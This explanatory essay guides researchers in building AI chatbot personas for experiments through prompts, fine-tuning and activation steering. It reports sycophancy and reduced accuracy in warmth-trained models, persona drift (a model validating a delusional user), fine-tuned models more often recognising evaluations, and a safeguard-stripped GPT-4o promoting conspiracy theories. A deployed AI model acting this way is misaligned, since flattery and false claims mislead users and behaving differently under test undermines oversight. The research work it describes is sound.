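Once the pilot gives no more reason for changes, researchers freeze the prompt, the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how random the word choice is. If they changed the prompt after the first real participant, people in the same arm would receive different treatments. Becker and colleagues ask researchers to publish the full prompt, model version and sampling settings, and to report features of the chat window such as the agent's name, picture and any typing delay.

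The chat window can itself be a treatment. In another of their experiments, 426 students discussed an assignment with an AI teacher. The only planned difference was whether students learned that the AI would share the conversation with their human teacher. Both the survey and the chat window named that teacher. Students who believed the chat was confidential sent 2.93 messages on average, compared with 2.34 for the others. A careless label that appears in only one arm could have a similar effect.

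### How the hidden prompt reaches participants

Participants usually meet the persona inside an online survey. The survey software assigns each participant to an experimental arm, and a separate program runs the chat, as in DiSCoKit, the toolkit from Banks and colleagues. Each time the participant sends a message, the chat program sends the model the hidden prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, because a model used this way retains nothing between requests.

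The middle layer assembles the text again for every reply, so it can also change the prompt mid-conversation. Banks and colleagues did this in the poem experiment. After five minutes, the survey moved to a new page, and a new prompt told the chatbot to refuse further help with the poem but keep chatting about other things. In the study of quarrels, the same method could turn a neutral adviser into an agreeing one after three exchanges, with a survey question before and after the switch. The model's input would still include its earlier neutral replies, though, so it might stay neutral. A pilot would therefore have to test the switch as well as the two prompts.

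Several toolkits, including DiSCoKit and Garvey and Blanchard's LUCID, supply the middle layer ready-made. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a chat window that works in any survey platform that can embed a web page. The open-source application *surveychat* keeps a whole experiment in a single settings file.

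| Toolkit | What researchers control | Prompt changes in mid-conversation | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | Chatbot behaviour and random assignment | Supports "ongoing behavioral manipulations" | Captures full conversations |
| Simple Chat | Prompt, model, who speaks first, limits on turns and length; can give each participant a different prompt | Sets the prompt when the chat opens | Stores them in a database together with the hidden prompt |
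| DiSCoKit | Prompt, model and appearance for each condition | Can add or replace instructions whenever the survey moves to a new page | Stores every turn with its time and condition |
| *surveychat* | Prompt and model for each condition; assigns conditions itself | Describes only one fixed prompt per condition | Stores nothing on its server; participants paste the transcript into the survey |

An experiment whose persona changes partway through needs DiSCoKit or LUCID. Simple Chat suits studies in which the prompt includes something the participant has just written. Bermudez Schettino and colleagues use it to rebuild a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which the hidden prompt included the conspiracy theory each participant believed and their reasons for believing it.

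With *surveychat*, researchers avoid keeping private conversations on a chat server, but they depend on participants to paste in their own transcripts. Some will forget, and others could edit the transcript first. If people who disliked the chatbot are less likely to submit their transcripts, more will be missing from the arm with the less popular chatbot. The application also lets each condition use a different model, but studies of a persona are best run with the same model in every condition, because two models differ in far more than one trait.

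The time a reply takes to appear can also differ between arms. Simple Chat reveals replies at 20 milliseconds per character unless researchers change the code, so a 600-character reply takes 12 seconds to appear and a 300-character reply takes six. If the agreeing adviser writes longer replies, its users wait longer and have more time to think. The length limit in the shared block therefore helps keep waiting times similar, as well as making the arms look alike.

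### Why one prompt produces uneven behaviour

Replies can differ even when the settings are frozen, because the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of candidates. Suppose the agreeing adviser has written "You were" and the next word is "right" with probability 0.6, "hurt" with probability 0.3 and "unfair" with probability 0.1. About one reply in ten will then begin by criticising the user, and every later word is chosen to follow from that beginning.

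Researchers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, written T. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities at T = 1, the probability of word i becomes

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 0.5, this means squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. "Right" rises to 0.78, "hurt" falls to 0.20 and "unfair" to 0.02. Some models also accept a seed, a number intended to make the random draws repeatable. In tests by Becker and colleagues, seeds reduced but did not eliminate the variation between replies.

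Variation unrelated to the participant mostly adds noise. A conflict between the prompt and the model's training is a bigger problem because it shifts the persona's behavior in one direction. Developers train chatbots to be polite and cooperative, so a persona that agrees is easy to maintain, while a harsh or stubborn one may soften after a reply or two. The two arms then differ less than their prompts do. Researchers can overcome this. Becker and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small model, play an uncooperative subordinate, and participants rated it far more resistant than the cooperative version (d = 2.18).

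One suggestion for difficult cases is to present the unpleasant behaviour as a service. The prompt might explain that the chatbot is part of a training course and that its rudeness helps employees practise with difficult customers. But if only one arm's prompt includes this explanation, the arms differ in what the model is told about the situation as well as in rudeness. It would be cleaner to tell both chatbots that they are part of the course.

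Participants can also ask the chatbot for something outside its persona's role. Becker and colleagues mention people who demand the correct answer, paste the whole assignment into the chat or tell the chatbot to drop the task and tell a joke. Models tend to revert to ordinary helpfulness unless the prompt has a rule for such requests. In a study of sycophancy, participants may tell the chatbot to "be honest with me". They are more likely to do this in the arm where the chatbot agrees with them, because its agreement can make them suspicious. If the chatbot complies, the participants who most distrust flattery will receive less of it than others in that arm.

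Researchers should not drop participants for whom the persona failed, because that would leave the agreeing arm with the more trusting participants and undo the benefit of random assignment. Keeping everyone makes the measured effect smaller. Suppose the true difference between arms is 0.5 points, and the persona fails completely for 7% of the agreeing arm, who respond as they would have to the neutral adviser. The observed difference is then 0.93 × 0.5, or about 0.47. With a 30% failure rate, it would be 0.35. Researchers can estimate the failure rate by checking transcripts, and some have tested whether steered personas withstand pressure from users better than prompted ones.

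### Drift in long and emotional conversations

A persona can also change without anyone asking it to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations while it played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and while it answered as itself. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the ordinary answers, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual role as a helpful assistant.

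Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic. The tested models stayed close to their usual role when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one case study, a user with growing delusions about AI sentience mentioned that relatives were worried, and Qwen 3 32B replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

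Drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a steady build-up over turns. The content of that message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), though it explained little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Replies tended to be far from the model's usual role when users disclosed distress or pressed the model about its inner life, and close to it when users asked for practical instructions.

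In an experiment on emotional support, drift therefore depends partly on who the participant is. A neutral adviser might stay neutral with someone who wants help wording an apology but become effusive with someone in despair. The arms would then differ least for the most vulnerable participants, who are often the focus of such studies.

The findings do not transfer directly to prompted personas, because the models had no system prompt and drifted away from their default behaviour. A prompted persona may instead drift back towards it. Lu and colleagues describe one conversation in which the user's first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. After several requests for explanations, the model returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request about half the time. They also cite Li and colleagues, who found that personas set by a system prompt weaken within a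 few turns as the model's attention to the prompt declines.

None of the three was a frontier model, and simulated users may not write like people in distress. Still, the risk is serious enough that researchers should measure the trait at each turn instead of averaging it over the whole conversation. They can also keep chats short or, if their toolkit allows it, repeat the instructions partway through, though they would need to confirm in a pilot that the reminder works.

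### When the provider changes the model

Researchers who rent a commercial model cannot fully control whether it stays the same. Becker and colleagues note that providers update and withdraw models, sometimes without an announcement or a new version number, and that early versions of GPT-4 changed considerably within a few months. If both arms run side by side, an update affects them at the same time and people recruited on the same day remain comparable, but the final result mixes the effects of the chatbot before and after the update. If one arm runs in March and the other in April, an update between them becomes a confound.

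Using a model version with a date in its name offers some protection against changes to the model. The safest option is to run an open model on the researchers' own server, where nobody else can alter it. Researchers who need a commercial model can send it the same test messages every day and compare its answers with those from the pilot. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar when they scored replies to 60 standard openings.

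## How is a persona built by fine-tuning?

A model's training can work against a system prompt. Fine-tuning can reduce this conflict by training the persona into the model.

In the most common method, supervised fine-tuning, each training example consists of a conversation so far, x, and the reply that the model should learn to give, which is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

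L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example reply. Suppose that the reply begins with "We'll" and the model gives this word a probability of 0.02. The word then adds 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the word adds only 1.6.

The sum includes every token and gives no extra weight to those that express the trait, so the model learns whatever the example replies have in common, including their length, layout and mistakes.

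### From donated chats to a warm model

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer and measured how their accuracy changed. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. A similar procedure would work for other personas.

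The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They filtered out unsuitable content, sorted the rest into six types (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and other) and sampled equally from each. This left 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They balanced the types to keep the models from learning things other than warmth. Mostly creative conversations would have taught creative writing as well, and leaving out refusals might have taught the models to stop refusing.

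GPT-4o then rewrote every reply. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full rewriting prompt. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to add empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we", but also to preserve all facts, leave code and quotations alone and add little length. They compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If 2% of the rewrites (about 73 replies) had altered a fact, a random sample of 50 could still include none of them, with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

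Some traits are harder than others to add to a reply without changing its content. A warm reply can give the same answer as a cool one. But if someone asks whether they were wrong in a quarrel, the content is the verdict, and a sycophantic rewrite has to change that verdict. Researchers can then hold constant only the surrounding facts, the length and the format.

For the four models with downloadable weights, Ibrahim and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

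W + (α/r)·BA.

B and A are thin matrices that share an inner dimension r, and α sets the size of the addition. The researchers used r = 8, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This let them train most of the models on a server with two graphics processors. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service.

The last choice is when to stop training. Ibrahim and colleagues trained each model for ten passes through the data, saved copies (checkpoints) along the way, and scored the warmth of each copy's replies to 1,500 new prompts. The score measures how much more likely the small language model GPT-2 is to produce a text after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes and then levelled off, so they used the copies from the second pass. Human raters confirmed that these were warmer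 than the original models.

The automatic score may not measure finer differences well, though. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which the score matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, but researchers who choose a checkpoint by trait strength would benefit from having people rate several checkpoints.

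### What warmth training did to accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models before and after warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. In their main regression, the average increase for plain questions was 7.43 points, well below the 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract.

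The gap between the warm and original models grew when the user seemed vulnerable. The researchers added to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship with the model, or stakes. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and it shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deference to it.

Sycophancy here means affirming the user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. To measure it, the researchers asked each question with and without a mistaken belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. When users did neither, the gap was 6.8 points. So roughly four of the 11 points come from extra agreement with the user, and the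 rest from a general loss of accuracy.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several possible causes of these losses other than warmth. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

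In the most informative check, the researchers also trained three of the models, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, on the same conversations with replies in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth, not the training process, probably caused the warm models' higher error rates.

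### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues dispute this, arguing that training on ShareGPT can itself make a model less reliable because the dataset's long, casual chats are very unlike the test questions. To separate this effect from that of warmth, they rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations. They then took three models of about 8 billion parameters and trained one copy of each on the original ChatGPT replies, which they call the "no-tone" version, and another on warm rewrites.

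Training with no change of tone made performance much worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.39 to 0.25, while the warm version scored 0.41. The table gives some of the results. Its last column compares two models trained on the same conversations, so it isolates the effect of warmth better than the column before it.

| Model and test | Untouched | No-tone | Warm | Warm minus untouched | Warm minus no-tone |
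|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Llama, misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama, general knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3, general knowledge | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek, general knowledge | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek, mathematics | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 | −0.23 | +0.04 |

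The DeepSeek mathematics result shows how misleading an untouched model can be as a baseline. Warmth seems to lower the score by 23 points compared with the untouched model, but it doesn't lower the score compared with the no-tone model.

The full results are more mixed than the Llama mathematics score suggests. Apart from a test of empathy, Shi and colleagues ran ten tests on each of three models. The no-tone version scored lower than the warm one in 16 of these 30 comparisons, higher in 11, and the same in three. Most of the support for their argument comes from DeepSeek, where the no-tone version did worse on eight of the ten tests, compared with only three for Llama. Many of the gaps are just one or two hundredths, too small to mean much on tests of a few hundred questions.

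The fall in the GSM8K mathematics score to 0.25 may partly reflect a change in how the model sets out its answers rather than a lost ability to do arithmetic. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a detailed warm system prompt alone raised the untouched Llama model's score from 0.39 to 0.65. They suggest that the prompt helped the model organise its reasoning.

### What each side has shown

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, partly because the two teams never ran the same control on the same model. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model both teams trained, and Ibrahim and colleagues made no cold version of it. It was also the model that lost general knowledge in their tests, which fits the idea that fine-tuning itself harms small models more.

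Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily, on about five times as much material and at twice the learning rate. They made one pass through 15,870 conversations, while Ibrahim and colleagues made two passes through 1,617. The corpus may cause most of the harm when small models are trained heavily, and warmth may cause most of it when larger models are trained lightly.

Neither control is quite right. The cold models face the problem that any opposite persona does. Their change in accuracy is the sum of two effects:

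(cold − untouched) = effect of training on these conversations + effect of coldness.

A sum near zero could mean that both effects are small, or that the corpus did harm and a direct, concise style offset it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. The two versions of GPT-4o were also trained differently, because the cold one was unstable in training and needed a lower learning rate.

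The no-tone models have a different weakness. They learned from ChatGPT's original replies, whereas the warm models learned from replies rewritten by a language model. Rewriting may make a reply tidier or clearer as well as warmer. If so, the warm models had better training data, and the comparison understates the harm from warmth.

Ibrahim and colleagues report that warmth makes models more sycophantic, but Shi and colleagues' test could hardly have detected this effect. It asks a model to choose between answers after a user has stated an opinion, and the unmodified models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time.

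Some of their other results suggest that warmth does have a downside. They trained a third copy of each model on "adaptive" rewrites, which were warm for emotional topics but direct or firm elsewhere. On a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure, the uniformly warm version scored below the adaptive one for all three models (0.42 against 0.70 for Llama). Both versions were trained on rewritten replies to the same conversations, so the choice of conversations can't explain the gap. However, the adaptive data also taught models to correct users firmly, which may have raised the adaptive version's score.

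I would put the balance this way:

Shi and colleagues showed that, at least in small models, fine-tuning on the original corpus can do as much damage as fine-tuning on the warm version, but they did not show that warmth was harmless in the larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that style greatly affects accuracy when the conversations are the same, but not how much of that effect is due to added warmth. Both papers tested only models, so neither shows whether people who talk to a warm model end up believing more falsehoods.

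### The comparison model that an experiment needs

A fine-tuned persona needs a comparison model trained on the same data without the trait. An untouched model differs from the persona in training as well as in trait:

(persona − untouched) = (persona − matched model) + (matched model − untouched).

Only the first term on the right is about the trait. If participants in one arm talk to a warm fine-tuned model and those in the other talk to the original, any difference in beliefs between the arms could come from warmth, errors the corpus introduced, or a change in reply length.

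In the invented study of quarrels, researchers could collect 2,000 conversations about quarrels and have one language model rewrite every reply twice, once following the instructions for the agreeing adviser and once following those for the neutral adviser, at the same length and in the same tone. They would then train two copies of the same model with identical settings, one on each set of rewrites. Both sets of replies go through a rewrite, which avoids the weakness of the no-tone models, and the comparison is neutral instead of opposite, which avoids the weakness of the cold models. An untouched model would be a useful third arm if the researchers want to know how the persona compares with an existing product.

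Even a matched pair needs testing for side effects, because fine-tuning for one trait can introduce others. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on sycophantic data made three of four models significantly more likely to recognise that they were being evaluated, with little change in other tests. A model that recognises tests might behave differently in them than it does with participants, so researchers should also check its replies in realistic pilot conversations.

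### Fine-tuned models in experiments with people

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned and prompted models in a human experiment. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, and used the earlier ratings to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. They fine-tuned one model on each person's individual preferences and another on the same ratings pooled across everyone. Participants talked to both of these models, the original model and a model with a personalised prompt, without knowing which was which.

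Kirk and colleagues found that people rated the personalised model 5.78 points above the untouched one on a scale from 0 to 100. People also rated the pooled model 4.33 points above the untouched one, so about three quarters of the apparent benefit of personalisation came from training on human preferences in general. Without the pooled model, the researchers would have attributed the full 5.78 points to personalisation.

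The training also changed traits unintentionally. Language models that scored the conversations rated the fine-tuned models higher on sycophancy (by 0.50 on a 10-point scale) and on relationship-seeking (by 0.63), meaning behaviour that presents the chatbot as a companion. First replies were 71 characters longer, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose that reply. Because these traits changed together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of sycophancy. It shows what people like in the short term, but it didn't measure whether the models changed anyone's beliefs.

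Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals and a prompt to set its persona. In their first study, 1,092 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards. The model was prompted to argue either for or against the theory. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it.

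The fine-tuning turned out to be unnecessary. When Costello and colleagues repeated the study with standard GPT-4o and 814 people, the model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, as the altered one had, and belief rose by 11.9 points. Even when arguing against conspiracy theories, the altered model made more false claims (11.8% of those checked, compared with 4.5% for the standard model). The two studies recruited people separately, so this is not a randomized comparison, but if the comparison group had talked to an untouched model, a side effect like this would have been confounded with the effect of the persona. Hackenburg and colleagues have also used specially trained models in experiments on political persuasion.

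### When is it worth the cost?

Researchers can reword a prompt in a minute, but to revise a fine-tuned persona they have to rewrite the data, retrain both models and test them again. The extra work doesn't always produce a better persona. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) had 90 people rate messages encouraging them to exercise, and found no credible difference between a fine-tuned GPT-4o and the same model with a simple prompt. Because these were single messages, the study provides little evidence about whether a persona lasts through a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues used prompts and an editing step instead of fine-tuning for their three-week experiment on sycophancy.

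Fine-tuning makes more sense when a pilot shows that the model doesn't follow the prompt. This problem may become more common as safeguards improve. Costello and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so a prompt that worked on GPT-4o would have failed on it. Fine-tuning also suits traits that are easier to show than to describe, such as a style that people have rated highly without being able to say why.

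The other good reason to fine-tune is that the research question is about training itself. Companies often give their chatbots a character through training, and a prompt may not reproduce the side effects of that training. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt instead, accuracy fell less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently across models. It still dropped by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated false beliefs. An experiment on people that used only the prompted version could therefore underestimate the harm from a model trained to be warm.

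## How is a persona built by steering a model's activations?

Researchers can steer one model to show mild, moderate or strong warmth by scaling the vector they add to its activations. Subtracting the vector should bring out the opposite trait. A fine-tuned model expresses its trait at one strength, so researchers who want to compare strengths need a separate model or checkpoint for each.

### A direction inside the model

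A language model represents each token of a conversation as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists using the rest of the conversation. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each list has 8,192 numbers. The early layers mostly handle low-level features of the text, and the last ones prepare the choice of the next token. More abstract properties, such as tone, are easiest to change in the layers between.

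The simplest steering vector is a difference between two averages, both taken at the same layer:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

While the model writes, researchers replace each list of activations a at that layer with

a + λv,

where the multiplier λ sets the dose. Lists of two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that activations average (3, 1) in agreeing replies and (1, 2) in critical ones, so v = (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, the list (2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5), which is closer to the agreeing average. With λ = −0.5 it becomes (1, 2.5), and λ = 0 gives the default model.

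Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find such vectors. Researchers supply a trait and a description of it. The software then writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, records the model's activations during both kinds of reply, and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting vector might be correlated with the trait without causing it, so Anthropic tested whether adding it changed what two small open models wrote. Adding the vector for sycophancy, here meaning insincere flattery, led the models to flatter users, and adding the one for "hallucination" led them to make things up.

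Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of replies share and keeps every difference between them. If the agreeing replies were also longer and more cheerful, the vector will probably make the model more long-winded and cheerful too. A badly worded prompt has the same problem, but researchers can reread a prompt, whereas they can't tell what a vector does by looking at its 8,192 numbers. When Anthropic researchers searched a large set of real conversations for text that activated the sycophancy vector, some of the results were requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, which suggests that a direction can cover more than the trait it is named for.

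### Can readers tell the doses apart?

Most tests of steering have used software to judge the text, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) used human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They made a vector for each of six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments, subtracting the average activation for the other categories from the average for the target emotion. They added each vector to every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at eight strengths, from λ = 0 to 0.35. The model responded to 19 prompts, and 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of the texts, scoring each emotion from 0 to 7.

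Perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest dose, and fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger and sadness rose less. Joy peaked at 4.63 when λ was 0.30, then fell to 3.83 at the highest dose. Surprise did not rise (1.47 to 1.18), although Diallo and colleagues built its vector the same way as the others. The texts stayed clear up to a λ of about 0.15 and became harder to understand above that.

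Steering towards one emotion also made the texts convey related ones. People found texts steered towards anger angrier, but also sadder and more disgusted, and they found texts steered towards fear sadder too. An automatic emotion classifier missed most of these side effects, though it detected the extra disgust in the angry texts. Researchers who checked their experimental arms only with the classifier could have concluded that the arms differed in a single emotion when readers perceived differences in several.

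The study measured only single replies, so it doesn't show whether the emotions would last through a conversation. Its λ values also can't be compared directly with those in other studies, because the effect of a given λ depends on the vector's length, the model and the number of layers steered. A λ of 0.35 can be too strong in one study and barely noticeable in another.

### Training a vector instead of subtracting averages

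*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on people to use steering. Its lead author also led PRISM-X, the comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models. The researchers steered relationship-seeking, which they defined by two groups of behaviours. The first is human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The second is moves that build a relationship, such as gradually disclosing more about oneself and showing personal investment in the user.

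Kirk and colleagues began with contrastive pairs of replies to the same conversation, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Three language models wrote 5,510 cases from a rubric, in situations ranging from factual questions to requests for emotional support. A fourth model scored the cases for coherence, relevance and realism, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10. Many cases had several turns. The researchers split these at each reply and continued them from both the relationship-seeking and the relationship-avoiding version, so that the steering vector would work whatever the chatbot had said earlier. This gave 15,896 examples for training and 245 for testing.

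They then trained the vector on these pairs with a method called bidirectional preference optimisation. It adapts the preference training used in PRISM-X, but it changes only the vector and leaves the model's weights frozen. For a conversation q and a reply r, let

G(r, v) = log p(r | q, with v added) − log p(r | q, with nothing added).

This is how much the vector raises the log probability of the reply. With r⁺ for the relationship-seeking reply and r⁻ for the avoiding one, training reduces the average of

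−log σ(dβ[G(r⁺, dv) − G(r⁻, dv)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), β is 0.1, and d is +1 or −1 at random. When d is +1, the loss falls if adding the vector favours the friendly reply. When d is −1, it falls if subtracting the vector favours the formal one. The researchers therefore train both ends of the scale, whereas with a difference of averages they can only hope that subtraction gives a sensible opposite.

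Suppose d is +1 and adding the vector raises the log probability of the friendly reply by 6 and lowers that of the formal reply by 4. The bracket is then 10, multiplying by β gives 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. A vector that changed nothing would give a loss of 0.69.

No formula determines which layer to steer, so Kirk and colleagues trained 32 vectors at various layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They first tried multipliers (λ) from −20 to 20 and found that the models behaved stably only between about −2 and 2. GPT-4o then scored replies generated within that range for relationship-seeking and coherence, producing about 1.2 million scores. They wanted a vector whose effect increased steeply with λ while the text stayed coherent. They gave these two aims equal weight and chose a vector for layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

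### Validating the dose

Before the main trials, 297 people rated and ranked replies at multipliers (λ) from −1.5 to 1.5, in both prewritten and live conversations. They rated relationship-seeking on six scales, such as cold to warm, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. The average rating rose linearly with λ, so participants perceived the levels in the intended order and at fairly even steps. Coherence showed no significant linear trend. But the six scales cover several impressions, so it is unclear from the study whether people were responding to the warmth, the jokes or the claims of a human past.

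Kirk and colleagues also compared steering with prompts that described equivalent levels of relationship-seeking. A language model scored relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale. Each unit of λ raised the score by 2.39 points in the steered Llama, while the equivalent step in the prompts raised it by 0.78 points in GPT-4o and 1.83 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This is only limited evidence that steering gives finer control. It compares a steered Llama with two prompted models from other companies, so the models may account for some of the difference. A steep slope also shows only that each step has a large effect, which doesn't make the control precise, and researchers could have made the slope for prompts steeper by writing more extreme prompts. The advantage of λ is that researchers can set it to 0.5 or 0.6 without having to describe the difference in words.

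The evidence on stability is stronger. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the chatbot to change its style partway through a conversation, for instance to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. These requests shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points on the 10-point scale, whereas the prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points. The unsteered Llama shifted about as much as the prompted models, so the stability came from the vector, not the choice of model. The vector probably has this effect because the software adds it at every step, whatever the user types.

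However, the researchers tested resistance at λ = ±1.5, while the trials used nothing stronger than ±1. Smaller multipliers may be easier to override. At λ = 0, no steering keeps the model at its default if a participant asks it to be friendlier. Kirk and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the contrast between positive and negative multipliers. This keeps the treatment stable, but it brings back the problem of opposite personas.

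They also ran the steered model on 12 standard benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, mathematics and safety. With λ between −1 and 1, most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's, with the exception of sycophancy. Scores fell further at ±1.5, so the trials kept λ within ±1.

### Four weeks with a steered chatbot

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Safeguards included a button for reporting harm. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and took another survey a month later.

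People rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the avoiding ones, averaged over the month, and 5.4 points more likeable, but not more helpful. The advantage in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, so an experiment with one session would have measured it at its largest. Ratings of the relationship-seeking chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the avoiding chatbots rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people rating the avoiding chatbots higher over time.

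Of the five doses, λ = 0.5 scored highest on engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future, and scores were lower at the strongest dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people dislike a machine that presents itself as too human, much as they dislike robots that look almost human. They doubt that garbled text explains the drop, because coherence did not fall noticeably in the calibration study.

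Some algebra shows why an experiment with only the two extreme personas would have missed this. The researchers fitted curves of the form

Y(λ) = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + β₃λ³,

leaving out the terms for time and the other treatments. The difference between the extremes is

Y(1) − Y(−1) = 2β₁ + 2β₃.

The squared term shows whether the middle of the scale lies above or below the average of the two ends. For engagement it was clearly negative, so the middle lies above. The term cancels in the main contrast between positive and negative multipliers, so researchers need intermediate doses to see a peak at all. Even with five doses, they know only that 0.5 was the best one tested, not exactly where the peak is. This matters because Kirk and colleagues place typical products of 2025 at about 0.3.

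The relationship-seeking chatbots also produced more attachment. Compared with the relationship-avoiding chatbots, they raised the feeling of being understood by 10.3 points and sadness at the end of a week's conversations by 6.0 points. Reliance and comfort with sharing personal information rose by less than 3 points each. Over the month, the feeling of being understood declined, while sadness at parting grew in every arm and grew faster with relationship-seeking chatbots. Much of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

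After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, participants' interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher, and their belief that AI systems really are conscious was 4.9 points higher. A single session made no significant difference to interest in companionship a month later and did not increase belief in AI consciousness.

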